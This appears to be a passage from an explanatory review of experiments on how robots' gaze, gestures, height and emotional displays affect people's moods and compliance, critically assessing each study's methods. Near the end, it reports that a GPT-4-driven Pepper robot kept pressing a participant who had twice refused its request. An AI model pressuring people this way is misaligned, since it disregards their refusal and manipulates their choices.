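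Gestures can also help people recognise the emotion in what a robot says. In *Effects of Robot Non-Verbal Behaviors on Human Emotion Recognition in Human–Robot Communication*, twelve adults heard a robot tell joyful and sad stories, and rated the emotions as clearer when its movements matched them. The sample is too small to establish the size of the effect, and the result concerns the emotions people recognised in the stories, not what they felt themselves.

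### The imitation game

*Mood contagion* is a shift in a person's mood towards the mood that another person or a robot displays. Xu and three colleagues tested whether a robot's movements can cause it in an experiment first presented in 2014, in which people played a game with the robot NAO. NAO stood on a desk and made a sequence of arm movements, pointing each arm up or down, and the player had to repeat the sequence in mirror image. The robot's words and voice were neutral and its eye lights were off, so only its movements expressed a mood.

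The players were 36 students in Delft, about a third of them Dutch and a third Chinese. Half played an easy version of the game and half a difficult one. Each student played ten rounds with a cheerful NAO and ten with a gloomy one, in an order that varied from student to student. The best player would win a prize. A hidden operator in the next room watched by webcam and entered each player's gestures. Nobody told the players to look out for the robot's mood.

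Players noticed the difference between the two moods in both versions of the game. They rated the cheerful robot as pleasant and active, and the gloomy robot as passive, with an average valence no different from neutral. The experiment therefore compared a cheerful robot with a passive one, so it can't show whether people catch a bad mood from a robot.

In the easy game, players reported feeling better and more excited with the cheerful NAO than with the gloomy one. Converted to *d*, the effect size used for the gaze experiments, the differences were large, at about 0.75 for valence (how good players felt) and 1.06 for arousal (how excited they felt). In the difficult game, the robot's mood made no reliable difference to how players said they felt.

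Scores followed the opposite pattern. In the difficult game, players repeated more sequences correctly when the robot was gloomy (*d* of about 0.6), while in the easy game the robot's mood made no reliable difference. Xu and colleagues had predicted that a gloomy robot would improve scores by lowering players' moods. Psychologists have found that people in a good mood tend to think more loosely and creatively, while people in a neutral or low mood pay more attention to detail, which players need to remember a string of arm positions.

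The settings that made NAO gloomy also changed the game, and Xu acknowledges that this could explain the scores. The gloomy robot moved more slowly and paused for longer after each movement, which gave players more time to memorise it. The cheerful robot also kept turning its head to follow its arms, which one player found distracting. Another player thought the slow robot made the game harder, because they had to remember the sequence for longer. Without these differences, the scores would be valuable evidence, because people can easily exaggerate their feelings on a questionnaire, but players competing for a prize had no reason to lose points on purpose.

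Another problem is that mood and performance changed in different people. Players of the easy game reported a change in mood but scored much the same with either robot, while players of the difficult game scored differently but reported no change in mood. Xu suggests that players of the easy game could hardly have done better, and that the difficult game had already lowered players' mood as far as a game can. But players of the easy game got only 72% of the sequences right, so they had plenty of room to improve. Xu also suggests that concentrating hard may weaken contagion, as another team found with pictures of virtual characters. This could explain why players of the difficult game reported no change in mood, but it makes it harder to argue that a change in mood improved their scores.

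The robot's pace explains the scores more simply than mood contagion does. To test which is responsible, Xu proposes showing people the gestures that express a mood first and then giving them a separate task. If a gloomy robot still improved their accuracy on that task, the timing of its movements couldn't be the reason.

The self-reported moods in the easy game are better evidence of contagion, but they have weaknesses too. Players rated their mood only after both sessions, so they had to remember how they had felt during the first one. By then they could also compare the two robots. In a pilot analysis, two people examined videos of the players and found no significant difference in visible emotion, and players smiled mostly when they made mistakes.

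In their comments, players readily explained the robot's mood. One thought it was unhappy "because I always made mistakes". Some said they had heard the mood in its voice, although the voice was the same in both sessions.

### A robot that leads a group

De Rooij and colleagues tested contagion in a busier setting, where people mostly talked to one another. They put 110 students into 29 groups, and a NAO led each group through five tasks about student health, such as listing what the word "health" brought to mind and choosing problems to solve. A hidden researcher triggered the robot's instructions. Each group's robot displayed a positive, neutral or negative mood throughout. Its words were the same in every version, but its voice, eye lights, head position, hands, and the speed and size of its gestures differed.

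After each task, participants rated the robot's mood, their own mood and how the work was going. The table shows the averages on scales of 1 to 5.

| Rating | Negative robot | Neutral robot | Positive robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| How positive the robot seemed | 3.49 | 3.71 | 4.17 |
| How positive participants felt | 3.79 | 3.79 | 3.92 |
| Cooperation in the group | 4.53 | 4.32 | 4.43 |
| Satisfaction with the process | 4.51 | 4.28 | 4.41 |
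| Being able to contribute | 4.37 | 4.30 | 4.41 |

De Rooij and colleagues found that the robot's expressions had no significant direct effect on how positive people felt, only an indirect effect that depended on how people perceived the robot. Positive expressions raised the robot's perceived mood by 0.473 points compared with neutral ones, and each extra point of perceived mood went with a rise of 0.485 points in the participant's own mood. Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect of 0.229 points. The direct effect was −0.099 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Together they add up to 0.13 points on a five-point scale, the same as the difference between the averages in the table.

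De Rooij and colleagues conclude that people caught the robot's mood if they perceived it, and suggest that many people missed or misread it. That is plausible, given how often people misread robots, but the analysis can't establish that perceiving the robot's mood changed people's own. The researchers can be fairly confident that the robot's expressions changed how people saw it, because they assigned the expressions at random, but they couldn't do the same with people's perceptions. A student who was enjoying the afternoon might well rate both her own mood and the robot's as good, especially as the two questions were on the same questionnaire. The ratings would then be linked partly because her mood affected how she saw the robot.

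The same problem affects the title's claim that the robot's expressions enhanced collaboration, satisfaction and performance. De Rooij and colleagues found indirect effects on all three, through perceived robot mood and then participants' own mood, although the effect on performance was not quite significant when they compared the positive robot with the neutral one. They measured performance by whether participants felt able to contribute and saw their contributions in the result, so nobody outside the group judged the work. In the simple averages, the groups with the negative robot reported the most cooperation and satisfaction. These differences are small and could be due to chance, but they don't suggest that managers should prefer a cheerful robot.

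As in the imitation game, people didn't see the negative robot as negative. They rated it 3.49, above the middle of the scale. It may be hard to make a robot as small as NAO seem bad-tempered.

The results also don't isolate the effect of the gestures, because the voice and eye lights changed at the same time. Participants said they paid more attention to NAO's voice (4.45 out of 5) than to its body language (3.48). Attributing the changes in mood to posture would require repeating the experiment with the same voice throughout.

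### Gestures compared with coloured lights

Some robots have no arms or head to gesture with, so designers often give them coloured lights instead. These lights are *robot-specific* cues, meaning they have no counterpart in human behaviour, such as eyes that turn blue to show sadness. An experiment with 80 participants compared them with *humanlike* cues. Each of four groups met a robot that showed either no emotional nonverbal behaviour, coloured lights, humanlike emotional behaviour, or both lights and humanlike behaviour.

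The humanlike behaviour significantly affected people's emotional state, how alive the robot seemed and how much people disclosed about themselves, while lights alone had no significant effect. But there was a trend for effects to grow from no cues to lights to humanlike behaviour, and people who met a robot with any nonverbal cue reported more positive feelings than those who met a robot with none. Lights may therefore have some effect, though a smaller one than gestures. With about 20 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

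The difference may be because people have spent their lives learning to interpret bodies, but have to work out what a coloured light means. If so, the gap should shrink as people get used to a particular robot. An experiment in which people meet the robot only once can't test this.

The result also raises a problem for the idea of contagion. If almost any expressive behaviour makes people feel better than none, they may just enjoy a lively robot more than a dull one. Stock-Homburg describes a six-month field experiment in which people interacted with a robot for longer when it displayed happiness or sadness than when it was neutral. If people were catching the robot's sadness, they would not be expected to spend more time with it. In both the imitation game and the group sessions, the positive robot was also livelier, with faster and larger movements. Xu accepts that players may have found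 the cheerful robot more entertaining, but argues that this would still be a kind of mood transfer. That stretches the term too far, since a comedian's angry complaints can also put an audience in a good mood.

Testing a lively but unpleasant robot would help to show whether robots change people's moods through contagion or entertainment. If people who worked with an angry, fast-moving robot became irritable, that would be good evidence of contagion, but if they were amused, entertainment would be the better explanation.

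### Copying the robot

Psychologists often explain mood contagion by mimicry. People copy one another's expressions without meaning to, and feedback from their own faces and bodies then shifts their feelings to match. Someone who sits opposite a slumped, slow-talking friend may slump too, and then begin to feel flat. De Rooij and colleagues also describe an explanation based on learning. People have so often felt good around cheerful people that seeing someone cheerful may be enough to make them feel good, without any copying.

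Hofree, Ruvolo and colleagues (2014), in *Bridging the Mechanical and the Human Mind*, found that people spontaneously copied the facial expressions of an android, a robot built to look very much like a human, when it was in the room with them. They did so even though they found the android unsettling and knew it had no intentions. When people watched a video of the same android, they copied it less strongly, and only if they thought it looked humanlike.

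This supports the first half of the explanation and shows that people can copy a robot's expressions without believing that the robot means anything by them. But copying alone isn't enough to establish emotional contagion, because the participants matched the android's expressions and still found it unsettling.

NAO's face is fixed, so people who mimic it can copy only its posture or the tempo of its movements. In the imitation game, players had to copy its arm movements. Xu had told them that only the direction of each movement counted, but the videos showed that some also copied the robot's style, which may have strengthened the contagion through bodily feedback. Quick, sweeping arm movements may also be more exciting to make than slow, small ones, whatever mood the robot displays.

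Another experiment in Xu's thesis avoided this problem because nobody had to imitate the robot. NAO gave a 30-minute lecture to two groups of university students, using cheerful gestures with one group and gloomy gestures with the other. The students at the cheerful lecture reported higher arousal, and an analysis of video recordings also found them more aroused and in a better mood. They rated the lecture and the gestures more highly too. This suggests that a robot's gestures can affect people who only watch. However, there was only one audience for each mood, and students in a lecture room affect one another, so a few who laughed or yawned early on could have changed the mood of a whole group.

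De Rooij and colleagues suggest testing whether mimicry matters by interfering with the cheek muscle that people use to smile. If a cheerful robot lifted people's moods just as much when they couldn't smile properly, feedback from the face would be an unlikely cause. Feedback from posture could still be a cause, and posture is harder to restrain and probably more important with a robot like NAO.

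### Telling researchers what they want to hear

Participants often work out what an experiment is about and, perhaps without noticing, give the answers they think the researchers hope for. Psychologists call the features of an experiment that invite this *demand characteristics*. A student who has played with a bouncy robot and then a droopy one, and must then rate the robot's mood and her own, could easily guess the hypothesis.

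The risk is widespread in this field. In Stock-Homburg's survey, all 61 studies of people's responses to robot emotions relied on participants' ratings of themselves, and most had fewer than 50 participants. Xu tried to reduce it by telling players to concentrate on the game and asking about mood only at the end. De Rooij and colleagues showed each group only one version of the robot, which made the comparison harder to guess, but they asked about the robot's mood and participants' own mood five times.

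But people don't always report an improvement. In *Exploring LLM-powered multi-session human-robot interactions with university students*, participants rated their mood before and after each of four conversation sessions with a robot that used a large language model. Their ratings didn't change significantly in any session. If participants routinely reported better moods to please researchers, these ratings should have improved. However, the experiment didn't vary the robot's gestures, so its participants had fewer clues than Xu's about what the researchers expected.

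Demand characteristics don't explain well why people spontaneously mimicked the android or how they scored in the imitation game. But the mimicry didn't show a change of mood, and the scores may have depended on the robot's speed. The direct evidence that people's moods moved towards the one the robot displayed comes mainly from questionnaires, with some support from the videos of the lecture. Researchers could get better evidence by measuring mood indirectly. For instance, participants could judge ambiguous faces in what seems to be a separate experiment, run by someone who doesn't know which robot they met.

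### Switching off a robot arm

A robot's movements can also affect people's feelings when the robot displays no mood. In *It was Tragic*, Oberlender and Erel (2025) tested this with an industrial robot arm that had seven joints and no head, face or torso, so a human shape can't explain people's reactions.

Forty students sorted screws by size for about two minutes while a robot arm leaned towards them, nodded and seemed to follow their work. An experimenter then asked them to switch the arm off to prevent overheating. For half the students, all the motors lost power at once and the arm collapsed, as such robots normally do. For the other half, the arm first folded slowly inwards, as if it were going to sleep.

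When Oberlender and Erel asked the students to describe the experience, 17 of the 20 who had seen the arm collapse used negative terms such as "dead" or "lifeless". Three of the 20 who had seen it fold up did, while most said that it had gone to sleep or returned to its place. In each group, 14 students discussed their own reactions to the shutdown. Eleven of those who had seen the collapse reacted negatively, compared with four of those who had seen the arm fold. One student said of the collapse, "It was tragic. It was kind of sad."

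Many of these words describe the robot rather than the speaker's feelings, just as people say a phone battery has died without feeling sad about it. The reports of sadness and unease are better evidence of emotion, but they came from interviews straight after the shutdown, and Oberlender and Erel warn that participants may have tried to please the researchers. The arm had also nodded and leaned for two minutes, which encouraged the students to see it as interested in them. Someone who switched off an arm that had only been moving boxes might have felt nothing. Oberlender and Erel expect shutting down a humanoid to have a stronger effect, but they haven't tested this.

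If the students' sadness was real, it was pity for the arm rather than contagion, because the arm hadn't expressed any sadness for them to catch. Unlike a caught mood, pity is about the robot and can give a person a reason to do something for it, such as leaving it switched on.

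## Whether gaze and gestures make a robot more persuasive

People who pity a robot or feel cheered up by one may still do what they had planned. To find out whether gaze and gestures affect decisions, researchers have a robot give people advice or ask them for something, then record what those people do.

*Emotionally Expressive Robots* (2025) uses the common definition of *persuasion* as an attempt to change or reinforce what people do, feel or think about something. *Compliance* is doing what someone else asks or advises while being free to refuse. A man may buy a gym membership just to end a sales pitch, while a woman who is fully convinced by the same pitch may never join. An experimenter who counted memberships would record only the man as a success.

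### Measuring compliance

One way to measure compliance is to see whether people change their answer to a question after a robot suggests a different one. In survival-ranking tasks, participants imagine, for example, that their plane has crashed in a desert, and rank the objects they have saved from most to least useful. The robot recommends a different order, and participants then give a final ranking.

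Suppose Anna ranks five objects, and the robot advises her to move the mirror up because she could use it to signal aircraft. The gap for each object is the number of places between Anna's ranking and the robot's.

| Object | Anna's first rank | Robot's rank | Anna's final rank | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Map | 2 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Torch | 3 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
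| Coat | 4 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Mirror | 5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | | | | 8 | 4 |

The total gap fell from 8 to 4, so by this measure Anna moved halfway towards the robot's ranking. But she chose to move only the mirror, from last place to second, which pushed three other objects down. This happened to put the torch where the robot had ranked it, but it also moved the coat further from the robot's ranking. An experimenter who counted only the changes Anna meant to make would conclude that she accepted one of four suggestions. Studies that score the task differently can therefore report different amounts of compliance for the same behaviour.

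The score also doesn't show why Anna moved the mirror. The robot's argument about aircraft may have convinced her, or she might have changed her mind anyway. To measure the effect of gestures, experimenters have to give other people the same advice through a robot that keeps still. If people close 50% of the gap with the gesturing robot and 40% with the still one, the gestures account for 10 percentage points.

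Other experiments give people a dull task and let them stop whenever they like. In *Effective Persuasion Strategies for Socially Assistive Robots*, Winkle, Lemaignan and colleagues had a Pepper robot ask people to repeat a wrist-turning exercise for tennis elbow, and counted the turns. Counting turns measures behaviour directly, but people may also carry on because they think the researchers want them to.

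### Two routes to persuasion

The *elaboration likelihood model*, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the 1980s, describes two ways a message can persuade people. On the *central route*, people think about the arguments and accept them if they seem good. On the *peripheral route*, they rely on cues such as how likeable or expert the speaker seems. "Elaboration" means thinking about the message, which people do more when they are willing and able. A patient choosing between two operations will probably want to hear the reasons for each, but may buy whichever toothpaste a friendly pharmacist holds up.

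If gestures are peripheral cues, they should have the most influence on people who are bored, distracted or unable to judge the advice for themselves. They should also work by making the robot seem more likeable or credible, so people's ratings of the robot should rise along with their compliance. And the effect should fade sooner than that of good arguments because, according to the model, attitudes formed on the central route last longer.

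Gestures and gaze could also help on the central route. A robot that traces the path of a signal from the mirror to the aircraft may make its argument easier to follow, and one that looks at its listener may keep him from daydreaming. Petty and Cacioppo's model allows the same feature to work by either route. This makes the model more realistic but harder to refute, because almost any effect of a gesture fits one route or the other.

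Psychologists can tell the two routes to persuasion apart by varying the quality of the arguments. If gestures make people think harder, they should help a robot with strong arguments but hurt one with weak arguments, because listeners would notice the weaknesses. If people use the gestures as a substitute for thinking, the gestures should help the robot whether its arguments are strong or weak.

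### The same message with and without a moving body

In *Designing persuasive robots* (Chidambaram, Chiang and Mutlu, 2012), a robot advised 32 participants on a ranking task, using bodily cues (gaze, gestures and distance), vocal cues, both or neither. People followed its suggestions more when it used nonverbal cues than when it used none, and bodily cues were more effective than vocal ones.

The size of the effect is very uncertain because the experiment had so few people and four versions of the robot. The experiment also can't show which bodily cue mattered, because the robot used all three together. Winkle and colleagues list it among the studies in which the robot's behaviour changed what people did but didn't significantly change how they perceived the robot. People's perceptions of the robot were still linked to how much they complied.

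To separate the effects of gaze and gestures, Ham, Cuijpers and Cabibihan (2015), in *Combining Robotic Persuasive Strategies*, had a NAO robot tell Aesop's fable of the boy who cried wolf to 64 people in Singapore, who listened in pairs. For each pair, the robot used gestures, gaze, both or neither. The researchers programmed its movements from a video of a professional actor telling the story, copying 21 of his gestures, such as cupping his hands to shout, and eight of his gaze movements. When the robot used gaze, it looked at the two listeners in turn; otherwise it stared at a point between them for the whole story, which took just under three minutes.

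Listeners then rated the lying boy from −3 to 3 on nine scales, such as "bad" to "good" and "wrong" to "right". Ham and colleagues took a lower average to mean that the listener had accepted the moral that lying is wrong. They excluded 16 people who had misjudged whether the robot looked at them, which left 48.

| | No gestures | Gestures |
|---|---|---|
| Robot doesn't look at listeners | 0.27 | 0.95 |
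| Robot looks at listeners | 0.45 | 0.07 |

On average, people judged the boy more harshly if the robot looked at them (0.26) than if it didn't (0.61). The difference is about 0.6 of the typical spread between people, a moderate effect. Gestures made no difference on average, but their effect depended strongly on gaze (an *interaction*). Gestures made the robot much less persuasive when it looked away. They seemed to make it more persuasive when it looked at people, though this difference was not significant (*p* = 0.10).

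Ham and colleagues conclude that robots become more persuasive when they look at the person they want to persuade. The averages for the four conditions seem to support a narrower conclusion. Only the robot that gestured while looking between its listeners, rather than at them, differed significantly from the others. The robot that used both gaze and gestures did not do reliably better than the one that used neither, and without gestures, looking at people seemed if anything to make the robot slightly less persuasive (0.45 against 0.27). The average benefit of gaze therefore comes from how badly the robot did when it gestured without looking at anyone, and the clearest practical lesson is to avoid that combination.

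Ham and colleagues suggest that listeners thought the gesturing robot was trying to persuade the person next to them. This contradicts *social agency theory*, which predicts that each added social cue will make people respond to a machine more as they would to a person. The suggestion is plausible, since people at a party can usually tell when an animated story is meant for someone else. But the robot didn't look at the other listener either. Repeating the experiment with one listener at a time would show whether the other listener's presence affected the result.

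The rating is also an odd measure of persuasion. All four groups rated the boy slightly better than neutral, even though he had lied repeatedly and lost his whole flock. Some listeners may have felt sorry for him. If a lively performance increased their pity, it would raise his rating and look like a failure to persuade. Excluding people according to what they noticed also partly undoes the random assignment, although Ham and colleagues found the same pattern among all 64 listeners. They also analysed the listeners as separate individuals, although two people who hear a story together can affect each other by laughing or fidgeting.

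Wills, Baxter and colleagues measured actual behaviour in *Socially Contingent Humanoid Robot Head Behaviour Results in Increased Charity Donations* (2016). At a public event at Plymouth University, they put a SociBot near the entrance to ask for donations to an autism charity. This robot has a head and shoulders but no arms, and its face is projected from inside. For 15 minutes at a time, it turned to look at people who approached, glanced between them if there were several, blinked, raised its eyebrows and returned smiles. For the next 15 minutes, it moved only its lips. It used the same script throughout, and the experimenter switched collection buckets whenever its behaviour changed.

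In 13 hours, the robot collected £61.41. The responsive version collected 32.2% more than the other, or about £35 against £26.50. A single ten-pound note could account for the whole difference. Wills and colleagues didn't record how many people gave or how much each gave, and they report no statistical test, so nobody can say how likely it is that the result was due to chance.

Even if the difference is real, it may have arisen because the moving robot attracted more attention, not because it was more persuasive. Some people who would walk past a still robot will stop for one that turns its head, and only people who stop can donate. The timing of the speech may also have differed, since the still robot spoke at fixed intervals whether or not anyone was listening. The study could have separated these explanations by counting passers-by, people who stopped and people who gave.

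These three experiments nearly isolate the effect of nonverbal behavior on persuasion, because they compared robots that delivered much the same message with and without certain cues. Ham and colleagues came closest, since they varied gaze and gestures separately. But a robot that gestures also makes more noise and is harder to ignore than a still one, and either difference could make it more persuasive. To rule this out, researchers could compare a robot whose gestures fit the story with one that makes the same movements at the wrong moments. If both were equally persuasive, the meaning of the gestures would hardly matter.

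### Being watched while making a decision

People are more likely to take a leaflet, pick up a hitchhiker or give to charity if the person asking looks them in the eye. Stanton and Stevens cited these findings in *Robot pressure* (2014) and expected a robot's gaze to have the same effect. Ham and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that supports this expectation. In it, a robot influenced people's decisions more when it turned its eyes or head towards them.

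Stanton and Stevens had 59 psychology students, 51 of them women, play a computerised shell game with a NAO. A white circle disappeared under one of three cups, and the cups changed places for four seconds. The robot then asked, "What is your answer?" while looking at either the student or the screen. Students played 48 rounds at four speeds and could ask the robot for help.

The students thought they were helping to test the robot's vision, but a hidden operator controlled the robot. In 16 rounds, the robot gave its opinion after the student answered. In eight of these, it agreed with a correct answer or corrected a wrong one. In the other eight, it recommended a wrong cup, so at least half of its advice to switch was bad.

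Students accepted the robot's suggestion 16.4% of the time at the slowest speed and 32.3% at the fastest. The robot's gaze had no overall effect on how often they accepted it. At the fastest speed, students were more likely to accept the suggestion if the robot looked at them, but at the three slower speeds they were less likely to. This interaction was narrowly significant (*p* = 0.039).

Stanton and Stevens attribute the reversal to how reasonable the request seems. A robot that stares at a student and recommends another cup seems out of line when she has clearly seen where the circle went, but helpful when she has lost track of it. Research on people has similarly found that eye contact increases compliance with legitimate requests and reduces it with illegitimate ones. The elaboration likelihood model also predicts that cues will matter more when people can't judge the answer for themselves,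 but it doesn't predict that gaze will backfire when they can.

The data fit this explanation less well than they seem to. Students did better at the fastest speed than at the second fastest, so the fastest rounds were not the hardest. If difficulty made the robot's gaze persuasive, the gaze should have worked at least as well at the second-fastest speed, but there it reduced trust. The percentages also come from very few decisions. The robot gave its opinion in at most 16 rounds per student, across eight combinations of speed and gaze, so each student averaged at most two disagreements per combination. The reversal could easily disappear if the experiment were repeated.

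The evidence that gaze affected the students' own answers is stronger. When the robot looked at them, they answered 0.6 seconds faster on average. They were also more accurate at the medium speed but less accurate at the two fastest speeds, even before the robot gave any advice. Stanton and Stevens compare this with *social facilitation*, the tendency for people to do better at easy tasks and worse at difficult ones when they have an audience. They think the robot's gaze put students under pressure and made them anxious.

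Since the robot looked at the students only after the cups had stopped, it couldn't have distracted them from following the cups. It may have hurried them into answering before they had worked out where the circle was. Stanton and Stevens also suggest that the gaze made students doubt their first impression, but doubt usually slows people down. In the game of Chicken against iCub, people took longer to decide after the robot had looked at them. The effects may have differed because iCub looked at players between rounds, while NAO looked at students as it waited for their answer.

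NAO's other lifelike movements had no effect. For some students, its body swayed slightly, as if breathing, or its head seemed to follow a cup. Many noticed the breathing, but it didn't change their behaviour. Others missed the head movements because they were watching the game. More gaze isn't necessarily better either. *Don't stare at me*, a follow-up that compared averted, constant and situational gaze, starts from the premise that too much gaze can signal threat, dominance and aggression.

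### A short robot and a tall one

Height is another nonverbal cue, and it is always present. Tall people tend to seem more persuasive, and Faber, Grishko and colleagues (2025), in *A Matter of Height*, tested whether the same applies to a robot that looks nothing like a person. They built a wheeled service table from stackable modules so they could set its height to 95 or 132 centimetres without changing anything else.

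Forty-four students each did a short computer task and were told the experiment was over. While each student waited for course credit, the table rolled in with a tablet showing an invitation to answer 300 optional questions. The table stopped 110 centimetres away and backed off a little when the student picked up the tablet. It had no voice, face or arms, and a hidden researcher steered it.

Most students in both groups picked up the tablet (17 of 22 with the short table and 15 of 22 with the tall one). But students in the short-table group answered more questions, an average of 132.9 compared with 80.6, and reported less discomfort (1.87 compared with 2.74 on a nine-point scale). Height made no difference to how warm or competent the table seemed.

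Both results are right at the usual threshold for significance (*p* = 0.05), so they need repeating. Students could quit only at the end of each 25-question page, so the difference of 52 questions is about two more pages per person. Students held the tablet in their hands while they answered, so difficulty reaching it on the tall table probably doesn't explain the results.

The students didn't mention the table's height when they explained why they had helped. They said they liked to help or were curious, and those who stopped early said they had an exam or had had enough. If the height affected them, they seem not to have known it. People often can't identify what influenced them, so comparing their responses to two versions of a robot is a better way to test the effect of its gestures than asking whether the gestures changed their minds.

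Faber and colleagues suggest that people comply with other people partly because of their power, but with robotic objects because they seem cute and unthreatening. *Impact of robot size and number on human-robot persuasion* (2024) reports something similar for humanoids. Its 73 participants found the small NAO more persuasive than the larger Pepper, though the two robots differ in many ways besides size. But Faber and colleagues also describe a study of telepresence robots, which show a remote person on a screen, in which that person had less authority when the robot was shorter than the participant. The usual association between height and authority may have applied there because participants were dealing with a human through the robot.

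### Whether emotion makes the difference

None of these experiments shows that a robot's cues changed people's choices by changing their emotions. Stanton and Stevens's explanation depends on anxiety, but they measured only answers and response times. Faber and colleagues did measure discomfort, but only after the students had decided how many questions to answer, so the discomfort could be a result of the decision instead of its cause. For example, a student who had just stopped after 25 questions might have felt awkward about refusing and described the robot as unpleasant.

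Discomfort doesn't seem to affect people's choices in a consistent way. Visitors in Plymouth told the researchers that the charity robot looked "creepy" or "scary", especially when it tried to make eye contact, yet this version collected more money. The tall table also made people more uncomfortable, but it got less help. This may be because dropping a coin in a bucket is a quicker way to get away from an unsettling robot than filling in a long questionnaire, or the two results may be unreliable.

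Buracchio, Callegari and colleagues (2025) tested the role of emotion more directly in *The Impact of Adaptive Emotional Alignment on Mental State Attribution*. Their NAO robot talked with university students for 15 to 20 minutes about exams, sleep and coffee, and argued that seven to nine hours of sleep and moderate amounts of caffeine help people study. For one group, software identified the emotion in each of the student's answers, and NAO replied with a version of its next line written for that emotion while its eyes changed colour. For the other group, NAO spoke neutral lines with its eye lights off. Students rated how much they agreed with six statements about sleep and caffeine before and after the conversation.

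Students found the emotional robot much more empathic than the neutral one, giving it 29.1 points for emotional responsiveness compared with 22.3, and were more inclined to credit it with thoughts and feelings. But it was hardly any more persuasive. Buracchio and colleagues report a significant change in agreement with only one of the six statements, which was that moderate caffeine consumption can help academic performance. Agreement rose from 2.9 to 3.6 on a seven-point scale in the emotional group. The test result they give for this (*t* = 0.49, *p* = 0.158) isn't significant by the usual standard, so there may have been no effect.

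To give the effect a better chance of appearing, the researchers analysed only conversations in which the emotional matching had mostly worked. They dropped three in which the robot had misread the student's emotions too often, and five with technical faults. This left 19 students in the emotional group and 15 in the neutral one, too few to rule out a modest effect. Many students probably also agreed already that sleep is good for exam results, which left little room for persuasion.

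In one contrary result, about 30% of the students who met the emotional robot said they might change how they studied, while nobody in the neutral group did. Buracchio and colleagues didn't check whether the students followed through. They also offered everyone a drink at the end. The two groups' choices didn't differ significantly, and it is hard to say which drink would have counted as following NAO's advice, since the robot had recommended two to four cups of coffee a day.

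The experiment tested emotional language and coloured eyes much more than gestures, so it doesn't show that emotional body language fails to persuade. It does show that a robot can seem more empathic without becoming noticeably more persuasive. In Winkle and colleagues' study, by contrast, people did more wrist turns when Pepper expressed goodwill or claimed to share their preferences, but they didn't rate the robot as more likeable or credible. Their ratings also didn't predict how many turns they did. Pepper's tactics were verbal, but the result doesn't fit well with the simplest version of the peripheral route, in which a cue makes the speaker more likeable and liking leads to compliance. Winkle and colleagues suspect that questionnaires are bad at measuring how people see robots.

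A robot's emotional display can also change people's behaviour without changing their mood, by giving them a reason to act. Faber and colleagues describe a 2012 experiment by Lilia Moshkina in which people responded earlier and faster to a robot's request to evacuate when it seemed nervous and afraid. They may have caught its fear, but they may also have concluded calmly that something was wrong. *Emotionally Expressive Robots* explains that a sad expression can increase compliance because people read it as disappointment and a need for help.

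To tell whether a robot's gaze affects decisions through people's feelings or through what they infer about the robot, researchers would need to change the feelings without changing the robot's behaviour. Social psychologists have done this in other settings by giving people a false explanation for their arousal. In a shell game, experimenters could tell half the players that a drink they had just had makes people tense. If the robot's gaze changes decisions by making people nervous, it should have less effect on players who blame the drink. If players follow the robot because its gaze makes it seem confident, what they were told about the drink shouldn't matter.

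### When a language model chooses the words and gestures

In most of these experiments, the robot followed a script. A robot that runs on a large language model can answer questions, respond to objections and choose gestures to go with what it says. This should make it more persuasive, particularly through the central route, because listeners can ask for the reasons that matter to them. This flexibility also makes the effect of gestures harder to measure.

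*Exploring persuasive Interactions with generative social Robots* (Vonschallen, Finsler and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for studying these robots. The researchers connected a Pepper robot to OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and used no hidden operator. Speech recognition transcribed the participant's words, and the model wrote a reply and selected movements from Pepper's repertoire by calling functions such as "bow", "explain" and "wink".

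Participants divided 100 Swiss francs among three fictional charities, 20 school lessons among five subjects, and 400 grams of food among five types of ingredient. After each decision, the robot argued for whichever option had received the least, and participants could question it before dividing everything again. Like the survival ranking, this method measures how much people changed their choices after hearing the advice. Vonschallen and colleagues based it on an earlier experiment in which people gave a euro to one of three charities, which could show only whether they switched. Using fictional charities reduced the influence of existing loyalties to real ones.

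In a pilot with 12 people, participants went along with the robot in 22 of 36 attempts (61%), and on average gave 32% more to the option it recommended. The actual increases were usually small, because the robot tended to ask for small changes to small amounts. With the charities, it suggested an extra ten francs, which would raise a 20-franc donation by 50%. People complied most often about food (9 of 12 attempts) and least often about the charities (6 of 12). The conversations didn't seem to change their general attitudes to these topics. One participant who said the robot wasn't persuasive at all had followed its advice all three times.

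The pilot can't show how much of this was due to Pepper's gestures, because the robot gestured in every condition. Vonschallen and colleagues varied its clothing and whether the model had been told about it. Most participants who commented on the gestures said they made Pepper seem more human, though one was sometimes unsure what the robot was trying to express. The pilot also had no comparison group that made each decision twice without advice, so some people might have evened out their allocations anyway.

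A larger sample wouldn't solve the problem by itself, because the model didn't behave the same way with everyone. It once kept pressing a participant who had refused twice, and in two other cases it didn't argue its case although it had been instructed to. If a model also paired its liveliest gestures with its best arguments, gestures would seem to persuade people even if they had no effect. Buracchio and colleagues avoided this by having an older model write eight emotional versions of each line in advance. They had tried generating the lines live, but the model sometimes changed the meaning, and responses could take more than ten seconds.

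Technical faults also affected what Vonschallen and colleagues could learn. The software misheard at least one word in 39% of the things participants said, and the robot paused for about three seconds before answering and couldn't be interrupted. They have since built a version that responds in under a second and lets people interrupt. Faster responses should make gaze and gestures more useful, because a nod that comes three seconds late confuses people more than it encourages them.

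All 12 participants thought the robot would be more persuasive if it knew more about them. *Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans* (2026) proposes a Knowledge-based Persuasion Model for such agents. A robot could also use what it knows about how a person reacts to its movements. If one customer tended to agree after it leaned forward and another after it looked away, it could adapt to each of them. Studies that use a fixed set of gestures, like those NAO copied from the actor, might therefore underestimate how persuasive such a robot could be.

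Researchers could still isolate the effect of gestures by having the model generate its words and movements as usual while a separate program blocked the arm movements in a random half of the conversations. The model wouldn't be told when its gestures were blocked, so it couldn't adjust its arguments. Gestures might affect what people ask, and so which arguments they hear, but any reliable difference between the two groups' final decisions would still result from the arm movements.

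## What the reviews of robot influence found

Many of the experiments described so far tested a few dozen people with one kind of robot, and some of their results conflict. Researchers who review a field collect such studies and look for a pattern. In a *narrative review*, they read the studies and describe what they find. In a *systematic review*, they decide beforehand which databases to search and which studies to accept, so that someone else could repeat the search. In a *meta-analysis*, they average the effect sizes from many studies.

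Reviewers seem to disagree about how much a robot's gestures influence people. One systematic review of persuasion experiments found that gestures had only marginal effects, while a meta-analysis ranked movement among a robot's more powerful social cues. The two teams examined different outcomes and combined their evidence differently.

### Four types of influence

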